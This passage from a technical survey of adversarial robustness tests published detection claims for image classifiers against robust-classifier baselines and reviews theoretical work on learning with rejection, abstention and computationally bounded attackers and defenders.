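| NIC | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis detector | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
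| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| NIC | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Noise and step-count test | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The gaps vary widely. The noise and step-count test is ahead of the classifier by only 2 points, which doesn't suggest a breakthrough. Miller and colleagues' detector is ahead by 45 points, and JTLA (on CIFAR-10) and Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector are each ahead by 46.

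Only the log-odds test and Jha and colleagues' detector fall below the comparison classifier, but a claim can pass this check and still be entirely wrong. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 attack on the log-odds test succeeded without a single detection.

The log-odds test also shows how much the implied claim depends on which experiment goes into the formula. Its headline result, a 99% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, converts to 93% with a clean error of 5%, above the classifier's 79%. The 66% in the table fits the developers' own adaptive test, in which the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. That harder test lowered the claim to a believable level, but its attack was still too weak.

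JTLA's result on MNIST can't be right, however good classifiers become. Its ℓ2 budget of 8.9 is far larger than the typical distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of another class. Suppose a picture of a 4 is at a distance of 6 from a picture of a 9. The attacker can submit the 9 instead. A good detector accepts it as an ordinary clean image and labels it "9", which is the wrong label for the original 4. A detector that handles most clean images correctly must therefore fail on most of them under attack. Yet Raghuram and colleagues' adaptive attack evaded JTLA at most 5% of the time, even though swapping in a real image needs no optimisation.

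### Fixed attacks and inexact comparisons

Most of these papers measured how well a detector catches fixed attacks, and their authors could object that they never claimed anything about other attacks. Tramèr treats such results as an approximation of the worst case, which is generous to a detector that nobody had tried to evade. Read narrowly, a 99% detection rate on a fixed attack applies only to that attack and doesn't imply a robust classifier. The objection is fair, but authors who make it can't also claim that the measurement shows a working defence. It doesn't apply to JTLA, whose figures come from adaptive attacks.

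Some of the budgets are also inexact. The 2.7 for Feinman and colleagues matches the average size of the changes in their experiments, but the theorem requires a maximum. Some of their attacks must have made larger changes, so a gap of 7 points means little.

Tramèr also chose detectors whose results were easy to convert, leaving out papers that report only an AUROC, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate of how common such claims are.

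The comparison classifiers raise a further problem, because a classifier trained for one budget needn't be the best at another. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr used a classifier that Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) had adversarially trained without extra data, and for ImageNet, classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues had released in 2019. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how the accuracy of 30 robust models falls as the budget grows, and found that the models' curves can cross. When they moved away from RobustBench's standard ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. A classifier trained for an ℓ2 distance of 2 might therefore do better at that distance than the 10% in JTLA's row.

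Scionis and colleagues propose a measure that would suit the check better. For each test image, they find the model that takes the largest perturbation to fool, then combine the sizes of these perturbations into one curve, the "defence frontier". No model in the collection can be above this curve at any perturbation budget. If a detector's implied classifier were above it, that classifier would have to be more robust than the whole collection, even with the best model chosen for each image.

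### The comparison in late 2026

Classifiers have improved since 2022. Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench, where the newest model dates from 2024, gives these best results:

- 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255
- 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5
- 62.12% on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255

These budgets set limits even though none is exactly half of a budget in the table of detectors. A model's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, and it can't exceed the model's accuracy on clean images. Five of the twelve detectors imply a classifier that exceeds those limits.

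| Detector | Implied classifier | Limit for the listed models |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 90% at ℓ2 0.85 | 87.28%, the best result at ℓ2 0.5 |
| NIC, on CIFAR-10 | 96% at ℓ∞ 2/255 | 95.2%, the highest clean accuracy |
| Mahalanobis detector | 81% at ℓ∞ 10/255 | 75.28%, the best result at 8/255 |
| Generative classifier | 80% at ℓ∞ 13/255 | 75.28%, the best result at 8/255 |
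| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 76% at ℓ∞ 5/255 | 62.12%, the best result at 4/255 |

These five claims would still be breakthroughs today. The limits apply only to models on the relevant RobustBench lists, and a very large network trained on web-scale data may be more robust than any ImageNet model listed there. To match Hendrycks and Gimpel's figure, such a network would have to beat the best listed result by 14 points at a larger perturbation budget. JTLA is a sixth, separate case because no progress in classification could make its MNIST result possible.

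The leaderboard isn't enough to judge the other claims. Miller and colleagues' detector implies 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45, where the comparison classifier had 30% in 2022. Classifiers are unlikely to have gained 45 points since then, but we can't check this on RobustBench, which lists ℓ2 results only at 0.5. The same is true of JTLA on CIFAR-10. Classifiers have probably overtaken Feinman and colleagues' detector and the noise and step-count test, since both were only slightly ahead.

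NIC's ImageNet claim, which implies 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, has probably been surpassed too. The most robust ImageNet model on the list has 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% at 4/255, and a straight line between those points gives about 75% at 1/255. Bunzel's survey has no matching list for feature squeezing or the two remaining MNIST detectors.

### Certified classifiers and detectors

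Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program proves that a defence holds against every perturbation within the budget. True robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under the strongest known attack. A weak attack can't inflate a certified score, so Tramèr used certified results as a separate test of the factor of two.

A certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The converse theorem implies that a slow detector exists with the same accuracy at 8/255. An efficient certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) reached 37% at that budget. The results were even closer at twice these distances, with 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the detector at 16/255.

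The agreement is striking, but it covers only two pairs of results. Tramèr also acknowledges that the check is less informative for certified defences, because unlimited computing time clearly helps there, since one could certify any robust classifier by trying every perturbation. A certified detector would therefore not be suspicious if it implied a slow classifier much more robust than today's certified ones. The close match may be due more to the proof methods of the time than to any limit on detection.

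More recent work on certified classifiers doesn't always use the same budgets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, tests CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and 8/255. Its results at 8/255 could update the second pair, but it has no results at 4/255 to update the 39%.

### A detector based on Lipschitz margins

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the detectors that look for successful attacks near a class boundary. They call a detector certified at a budget if it flags every perturbation within the budget that changes the classifier's label. This definition sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that flags everything would satisfy it. Robust accuracy with detection counts those false alarms as failures, which makes the conversion a useful test.

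The full guarantee requires a known value of L, the limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. Zhang and colleagues tested this case on SortNet, a network designed so that L is 1. The detector caught every attack on CIFAR-10, as the proof requires, at the following cost:

| ℓ2 budget | Clean images flagged | Robust accuracy with detection, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 68.5% |
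| 0.5 | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The last column is 100% minus the false positive rate, and SortNet's errors on clean images would lower these values. At a budget of 0.5, the detector implies a classifier with at most 41.5% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.25. The best listed classifier reaches 87.28% at twice that distance, so the detector passes the check easily.

Zhang and colleagues also compare it with a simpler rule, which flags an input if SortNet's certified radius, the distance within which its label provably can't change, is below the budget. At 0.3 this rule flagged 59.0% of clean images, nearly twice as many. By the paper's own formulas, however, the two rules should be the same. The certified radius is q/(√2·L), where q is the margin between the two largest outputs, so a radius below ε means that

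q < √2 · L · ε.

The new detector's test also contains the margin of the original image, which the defender can't observe. Replacing that margin with zero, its lowest possible value, gives this inequality. The lower false positive rate therefore probably comes from a different calculation of the radius rather than a better rule.

When the practical versions estimate L instead, the proof covers an attack only if the estimate is high enough, and how high it must be depends on the original image. Researchers can check this in an experiment, but an operator who sees only the submitted image can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

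Coverage also depends heavily on the attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the proof for one version covered 76.4% of successful fixed attacks but only 9.0% of adaptive ones. The detector still rejected all of them. A more cautious estimate of L raised coverage of the adaptive attacks to 98.0% but added about 2 points to the false positive rate. The adaptive attack was designed only to maximize confidence in the wrong label. A better attack might also lower the detector's estimate of L, which sets the threshold.

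The practical version also passes the check on ImageNet, though by a smaller margin. On an ordinary vision transformer with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, it caught 99.3% of fixed attacks and flagged 26.6% of clean images. If the network mislabels about 20% of clean images, these rates imply a classifier with roughly 53% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.5. The adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 54% at the same distance. The transformer had no adversarial training, so matching that classifier would be surprising, and the result should be tested with a stronger attack than the fixed one behind these figures.

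### A detector based on prime numbers

*Provable Adversarial Detection*, from a team at Fujitsu Research, also dates from October 2026 but offers a much weaker kind of guarantee. The detector makes a second version of each image by rounding every pixel value to a nearby prime number. For example, a value of 0.38 is scaled to 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit for that pixel determines whether the new value is 0.37 or 0.41.

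The detector then compares the image's neighbours in the classifier's feature space with its neighbours among the rounded images. An attack should move the image towards the wrong class in feature space without a matching change in the rounded version. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one set of points with those within another.

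The main theorem states that, with high probability, the mismatch for an attacked image differs from that for a clean one by at least

τ = max(τ₁, τ₂, 0),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are differences between bounds on the two mismatches. If both are negative, τ is 0 and the theorem promises nothing. A further result shows that a threshold on the mismatch rarely errs, but only when τ is above 0 and the measurement is accurate enough. The proofs also rely on assumptions about how the network's features respond to small changes. They cover only an image's nearest neighbours, while the working detector feeds six measurements at two scales into a trained classifier. So the theorem doesn't show that the detector catches every attack within a budget, which is what Zhang and colleagues prove when L is known.

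The same conversion applies to this detector's experimental results. On CIFAR-10, it was right 97.9% of the time against AutoAttack. If half the test images were clean, its false positive and false negative rates add up to 4.2%. With a clean error of 5%, and at a budget of 8/255, the largest in the paper's check of its theorem, this would imply a classifier with about 91% robust accuracy at 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an estimated 84% at 4/255, based on a straight line between its accuracy on clean images and its result at 8/255. The detector's result against a fixed attack would therefore probably be a breakthrough in classification.

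The team's own adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to between 84% and 90% across CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. With those figures, the same calculation gives 63% to 75%, which is no longer remarkable. As with the log-odds test, the claim became plausible after the developers ran adaptive attacks, and a stronger attack could lower the figures further. The attacker in these tests didn't know the secret bits, but the check still applies because, as Tramèr notes, the theorem extends to detectors that use randomness.

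## Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain, and their computing cost

Tramèr's theorem covers small changes to clean inputs, but not unfamiliar images such as house numbers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the perturbation budget and allows any test inputs. The paper was motivated by failures that a small budget doesn't cover. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19, and spammers get explicit pictures past filters by making conspicuous changes, such as adding a large coloured rectangle.

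In this setting, the learner trains on labelled examples, then receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs and may reject any of them. Attacks and harmless distribution shifts become the same problem, so one guarantee covers both.

### Two error rates

Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the test inputs. Each input has one correct label, which doesn't change between training and testing. PQ learning, as Goldwasser and colleagues call it, requires two rates to be small:

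- the error rate on Q, which is the share of test inputs that the system accepts and mislabels
- the rejection rate on P, which is the share of inputs from the training distribution that the system rejects

Nobody can promise few rejections on Q. If the test inputs have nothing in common with the training data, rejecting all of them is the right response. But a low rejection rate on P limits the rate on Q as far as the two overlap:

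rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If a system rejects 1% of clean inputs and an attacker replaces 10% of a clean stream, the system rejects at most 11% of the altered stream.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm that achieves this, searches for a second classifier that fits the training data just as well but labels the test batch differently. Let γ be the share of errors the operator will tolerate, and n the number of training inputs.

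1. Train a classifier h that labels every training example correctly.
2. Among all classifiers of the chosen kind, find the c with the highest score, which is (share of the test batch that is still accepted and on which c and h disagree) − (n + 1) × (share of training inputs on which they disagree).
3. If the best score is at most γ, stop. Answer with h on everything not yet rejected.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

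A single disagreement with h on the training data lowers c's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than the entire test batch could add, so the highest-scoring c always matches h on the training data. Each round rejects more than a fraction γ of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/γ rounds.

Few errors remain when the algorithm stops, because the perfectly correct classifier is one of the candidates and agrees with h on all the training data. If h mislabelled more than a share γ of the accepted test inputs, the correct classifier would score above γ, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

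Rejectron rarely rejects clean test inputs because they come from the same distribution as the training inputs, none of which it rejects. A simple rule that accepts thousands of random inputs will seldom reject another from the same distribution, and the limit on the number of rounds keeps the rule simple.

### An example with a threshold

Suppose inputs are numbers, and an input is labeled positive if it is at or above some unknown threshold. The training inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are labeled negative, and 7, 8, 9 and 10 are labeled positive. Any threshold above 3 and up to 7 fits these labels, and training produces a threshold of 5.

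An attacker replaces four of eight clean test inputs, so the batch becomes 1, 2, 8, 9, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 6. The tolerance γ is 20%.

| Round | Best alternative threshold | Test inputs in dispute | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5, three times | 37.5% | reject everything from 4 up to 5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6 | 12.5% | stop |

If the true threshold is 4, the classifier would have mislabelled all three copies of 4.5, so Rejectron's rejections were correct. If the true threshold is 6.5, those rejections were unnecessary and the classifier mislabels 6, but one error in eight is within the tolerance. The learner cannot determine which threshold is the true one, but the guarantee holds in both cases.

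For thresholds, a learner could do without the test batch by rejecting everything between 3 and 7. The batch is essential when the positive inputs form an interval and all the training examples are negative. The interval could then lie between any two neighbouring training inputs, so a learner that rejected every doubtful input would reject almost everything. Rejectron rejects only inputs in the gaps that contain a large share of the test batch, and labels the rest negative.

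Goldwasser and colleagues also describe URejectron, a version that ignores the training labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. Ignoring the labels can cause needless rejections. In the threshold example, URejectron would reject a cluster at 1.5 because thresholds of 1.2 and 1.8 disagree there, even though the labels show that 1.5 is negative. Ignoring the labels also lets it work with any number of classes and any separately trained classifier.

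The simplest version of URejectron was tested on handwritten lower-case letters. In one test, an attacker found letters that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. In the other, the test set also contained capital letters, which the training set did not. URejectron kept accuracy high in both tests, and most of the letters it rejected were repeated errors or capitals.

### The bound and its assumptions

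The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, since no threshold can make the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2.

With n training inputs and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever batch the attacker submits. The share of the batch that Rejectron accepts and mislabels, and the share of the original clean inputs that it rejects, are both at most

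γ = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this comes to 5.4%. The attacker may know the training data, the classifier h, the correct labels and the algorithm, and may have unlimited computing power.

Allowing arbitrary inputs makes the error fall more slowly as the data grows. When training and test data come from the same distribution, the error falls roughly as d/n, so doubling the data halves it. With arbitrary inputs, it falls as √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times the data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do better, and that the test batch has to grow along with the training set.

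The bound also assumes that some classifier in the class is always correct. If the best one has a small error rate on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee rates of error and rejection lower than on the order of the square root of that rate. An unavoidable error rate of 1% can therefore lead to errors and rejections of around 10%.

### Why practical detectors can still fail

This guarantee doesn't conflict with Carlini and Wagner's defeat of every detector they tested. Nine of the ten check one image at a time by a rule fixed in advance, so an attacker can search until an image passes and then submit it as often as they like. The tenth, the MMD test, checks whole batches, but it compares raw pixels, whereas Rejectron searches for inputs on which the classifier could be wrong. Rejectron also selects what to reject only after the attacker has committed to a batch, so Tramèr's theorem,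 which assumes a fixed detector, doesn't apply to it directly.

Like the MMD tests, Rejectron can miss attacks that make up a small part of the batch. A bound of 5.4% on 10,000 inputs allows 540 errors. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, as in the earlier stream, the batch contains about ten attacks, and all of them could succeed without breaking the guarantee. An operator can lower γ, but the limit on clean rejections then rises in proportion.

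For images, the classifiers' flexibility is the more serious problem. Even a linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values has a VC dimension of 3,073. With the dataset's 50,000 training images, the formula gives 143%, which guarantees nothing. Reducing that to 5% would take about 66 million training images and as many test images.

Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so for almost any batch there is a network that agrees with h on every training image and disagrees with it on every new one. Rejectron would find this network and reject the whole batch, clean images included. A smaller class of classifiers avoids this but may not contain a correct one.

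Finally, step 2 has to find the best alternative classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues do this by building an artificial dataset that contains n + 1 copies of each training input with h's label, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite of h's label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset has the highest score. For thresholds, one can try every gap between the numbers. But usually no classifier fits such contradictory data perfectly. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that finding the best imperfect fit is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

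### How hard PQ learning is

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced this optimiser with a weaker one. Rejectron needs agnostic learning, which means finding nearly the best classifier when the labels may be wrong in any way. The paper's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, needs only reliable learning. A reliable learner must produce almost no false positives and catch about as many positives as the best classifier in the class that has no false positives.

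Slice-and-Dice first trains an ordinary classifier and splits the inputs into two slices by predicted label, 0 or 1. Within each slice, it trains a reliable learner to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and rejects those the learner confidently assigns to the test set. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to reject. The learner needs only one-sided reliability, against false positives, because a false positive would reject a clean input.

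An example with four points shows why the slicing is necessary. Suppose the classifiers are lines through the origin, and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The test batch also contains (0, 1) and (0, −1). The training labels don't determine the labels of these two points, so the system has to reject them. But any line through the origin that doesn't touch them puts them on opposite sides, so no such line can separate both from the training inputs. Each slice contains only one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points.

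Kalai and Kanade also proved the reverse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. They appear to lie strictly between ordinary and agnostic learning, and two kinds of function on strings of bits illustrate this:

- A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Efficient PQ learners for parities exist, whereas several cryptographic systems rely on parities being hard to learn from noisy labels.
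- A conjunction is a rule such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off". Ordinary learning is easy, because one can start with every possible condition and strike out those that a positive example violates. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which join many conjunctions with "or". In May 2026 Klivans and colleagues still described learning DNF formulas as a long-standing open problem.

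So the ability to reject arbitrary bad inputs can make an easy learning problem hard, even for a rule as simple as a conjunction.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, sets a weaker requirement. The learner accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution. It may reject only if the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

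An MMD test also gives one verdict per batch, but passing it does not guarantee that the classifier is accurate. When a testable learner accepts, it guarantees its own accuracy with high probability, without using any test labels. It may still reject a harmless shift, because the definition only requires acceptance when the training and test distributions are identical. A stricter version, called tolerant, requires acceptance whenever they are close.

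Efficient algorithms exist when the training distribution is simple, such as a bell curve or random bits, even if the test distribution is arbitrary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which compares the averages of simple products of input values in the training and test sets, once for all inputs and once counting only those that the classifier labels positive. For suitable classes of classifier, if the averages match closely, low training error implies low test error.

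In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that the coarse verdict is no easier to obtain than individual ones if the training distribution can be anything. They turned a testable learner into a PQ learner as follows:

1. Run the testable learner. If it accepts, use its classifier and reject nothing.
2. If it rejects, it has told a set of m test inputs apart from a set of m training inputs. Replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time. The total change in the chance of acceptance is spread over m replacements, so at least one of them accounts for 1/m of it or more.
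3. That replacement gives a detector for single inputs, although a very weak one. With m = 1,000 and a total change of 50 percentage points, the detector's advantage may be as small as 0.05 points.
4. Use weak detectors of this kind to split the inputs into ever finer regions. Stop splitting a region once the testable learner accepts there, or once nearly all of its inputs come from one of the two distributions.

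The final system rejects regions where almost all inputs are test inputs. In regions where the testable learner accepted, the system uses that learner's classifier. It can give any answer in the remaining regions, because test inputs rarely fall there.

This converts a batch test into a single-input detector, which the experiments with MMD tests lacked. But it requires a testable learner that works on every region the procedure creates. It also means that the hardness of PQ learning carries over to testable learning. Learning a linear classifier in this setting is as hard as reliable learning, and so faces the known difficulty of learning DNF formulas, even if no data lie close to the boundary.

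There are two known ways around this. One is to let the learner choose points and query their correct labels before it receives the test set. Klivans and colleagues used such queries to build an efficient PQ learner for linear classifiers that works for any training distribution. It estimates the direction of the boundary, classifies only points far from the boundary, then rescales the remaining training points and repeats until few are left. For photographs, the chosen points might be meaningless images with no correct label.

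The other approach is to assume a simple training distribution, as Iterative Chow Filtering, also from May 2026, does. It rejects individual inputs. It fits a classifier to the training data, then searches for a polynomial that is much larger on the test inputs of one predicted class than on the training inputs of that class. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial exceeds a threshold, then searches again. Each step removes a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs, so few clean inputs are lost.

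Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared its running time with that of the best earlier PQ learners. Here d is the number of input values, and "polynomial" means at most a fixed power of d.

| Class of functions | Training distribution | Earlier | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a quadratic polynomial | random bits | exponential in d | polynomial |
| Combination of a few linear classifiers | log-concave, such as a bell curve | no algorithm | polynomial |
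| DNF formula of size s | random bits | about d to the power √s | about d to the power (log s)² |

For DNF formulas, this essentially matches the best guarantee for ordinary learning, so under this distribution, letting the classifier reject inputs adds little computation. But photographs are not distributed like random bits or a bell curve. The results show that structure in the training data can make PQ learning efficient, but nobody has identified such a structure for real images.

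### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must classify each input as it arrives and can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty, covers a stream of clean inputs into which an attacker injects any number of others. The learner labels each input or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Every wrong label counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) describes this as the online counterpart of PQ learning.

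The algorithm keeps track of all classifiers that fit the labels so far and measures how much they still disagree on clean data. It abstains if most of that disagreement would remain whichever label is correct. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more disagreement, so that a mistake removes a good part of it.

With thresholds, this becomes a halving procedure. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the labels so far have narrowed the threshold to the range between 3 and 7. The next input is 6. A positive label would shrink the range to three quarters of its size, and a negative label would shrink it to one quarter. The algorithm predicts "positive", so a mistake would cut the range to a quarter.

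Every mistake at least halves the gap, so after ten mistakes the gap contains less than 0.1% of clean inputs. The algorithm then abstains on inputs in the gap and makes no more mistakes, however many inputs the attacker injects.

This is possible only because some of the inputs are clean. If an attacker chooses the entire sequence, even intervals on a line are impossible to learn, with or without abstention. The algorithm also has to know the clean distribution to measure the remaining disagreement. *AbstainBoost*, the method in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), doesn't need to know the distribution, but it has to trade off mistakes against unnecessary abstentions.

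All these algorithms need the correct label after every input. Spam filters get roughly this when users report messages, but self-driving cars don't. The guarantee also limits only the total number of mistakes, so the first attacks may succeed.

### Detection and mitigation with limited computing

The 2020 guarantee allows the attacker unlimited computing power, although real attackers and defenders both have limits. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, built these limits into the definitions. The defender trains a model f and shows it to the attacker, who sends back an input x. The defender can then respond in one of two ways:

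- **Defence by detection** flags x or lets f(x) stand. It succeeds if f(x) is correct or x is flagged.
- **Defence by mitigation** may compute a new answer y, using private information or fresh training samples. It succeeds if y is correct or x is flagged.

In both cases, the defender must rarely flag clean inputs.

For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector counts as a mitigator if it returns the classifier's output f(x) as its answer. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender computes the mitigator's answer y and flags the input x if y differs from f(x). Each input has only one correct label, so if y is correct and differs from f(x), f(x) must be wrong.

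This conversion is faster than Tramèr's search through nearby images. But its guarantee is weaker, because a mitigator may still flag inputs, whereas Tramèr's classifier always outputs a label.

The argument fails for generative tasks, such as writing text. Two valid answers to the same request usually differ, so a difference does not indicate an error. Gluch and Goldwasser used this fact to construct a task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection.

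Every input in the task has a hidden difficulty level. A valid answer to an input of level k is itself an input, of level at least k + √k. Producing answers at higher levels requires more training samples, so a model trained on K samples fails around level K.

The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model's answers back into it until the model fails. If K is 10,000, this takes roughly 200 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The attacker then encrypts the hard input. Half of all clean inputs are also encrypted, so a detector can't determine how hard this one is. A mitigator doesn't need that information because it draws about √K fresh samples, or 100 in this example, which is enough to answer the hardest input the attacker could have made.

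### The 2026 revision

A heavily revised version of the paper appeared in October 2026, with Struss as third author and the title *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* It keeps the separation for generative tasks and adds a second one based on computing time instead of samples. In the new task, each input contains a point in a long calculation, and a valid answer continues the calculation from there. A defender who sees the input can do the extra steps, while a model fixed in advance can't have done enough of them.

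Both separations depend on cryptographic assumptions. Each needs identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data and, in this construction, lets the attacker check the model's answers to its own encrypted inputs. The task based on samples also needs

- strongly unforgeable signatures, which nobody can produce without the secret key
- zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone knows something, without revealing what it is.

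The task based on time replaces these with average-case non-parallelizing languages (problems that extra processors can't solve much faster) and incrementally verifiable computation (where a short proof of correctness can be extended with each step of a calculation).

For classification, the revision changes the definitions but keeps the idea behind the equivalence. A defence that answers again after seeing the input can still be turned into one that only publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs. The new defence needs about as much computing as the original uses for training and answering combined.

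The revision also corrects the comparison with *Beyond Perturbations*. In 2025 Gluch and Goldwasser called their definition of detection essentially equivalent to the one in that 2020 paper. The current version lists differences instead. For example, its defender commits to a model and a detection rule before the attacker chooses the inputs, and the definition doesn't limit how often the rule flags clean inputs.

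The main new result for classification, which needs no cryptographic assumptions, is that every learnable task has a transferable attack, a defence against all attackers below a certain size, or both. A transferable attack fools all defenders below a certain size, and they cannot distinguish it from clean data. The proof uses a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, one side has a good mixed strategy, and a program that picks at random from a limited number of small programs approximates it.

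Combining that many programs takes a lot of computation, so the winner needs roughly the square of the loser's computing power. If the loser is limited to a million operations, the winner may need a trillion. The result therefore doesn't determine who wins when both sides have equal computing power.

The promised defence can also be weak. Suppose a model can reach 1% error on a task and there is no transferable attack. With the constants that Gluch and colleagues choose, the theorem then provides a defence for which each small attacker either causes errors less than about 25% of the time or changes the share of flagged inputs by at least 0.005 percentage points. An operator would need hundreds of thousands of inputs or more to notice so small a change. It is still unknown whether the quadratic gap in computing power is necessary for classification.
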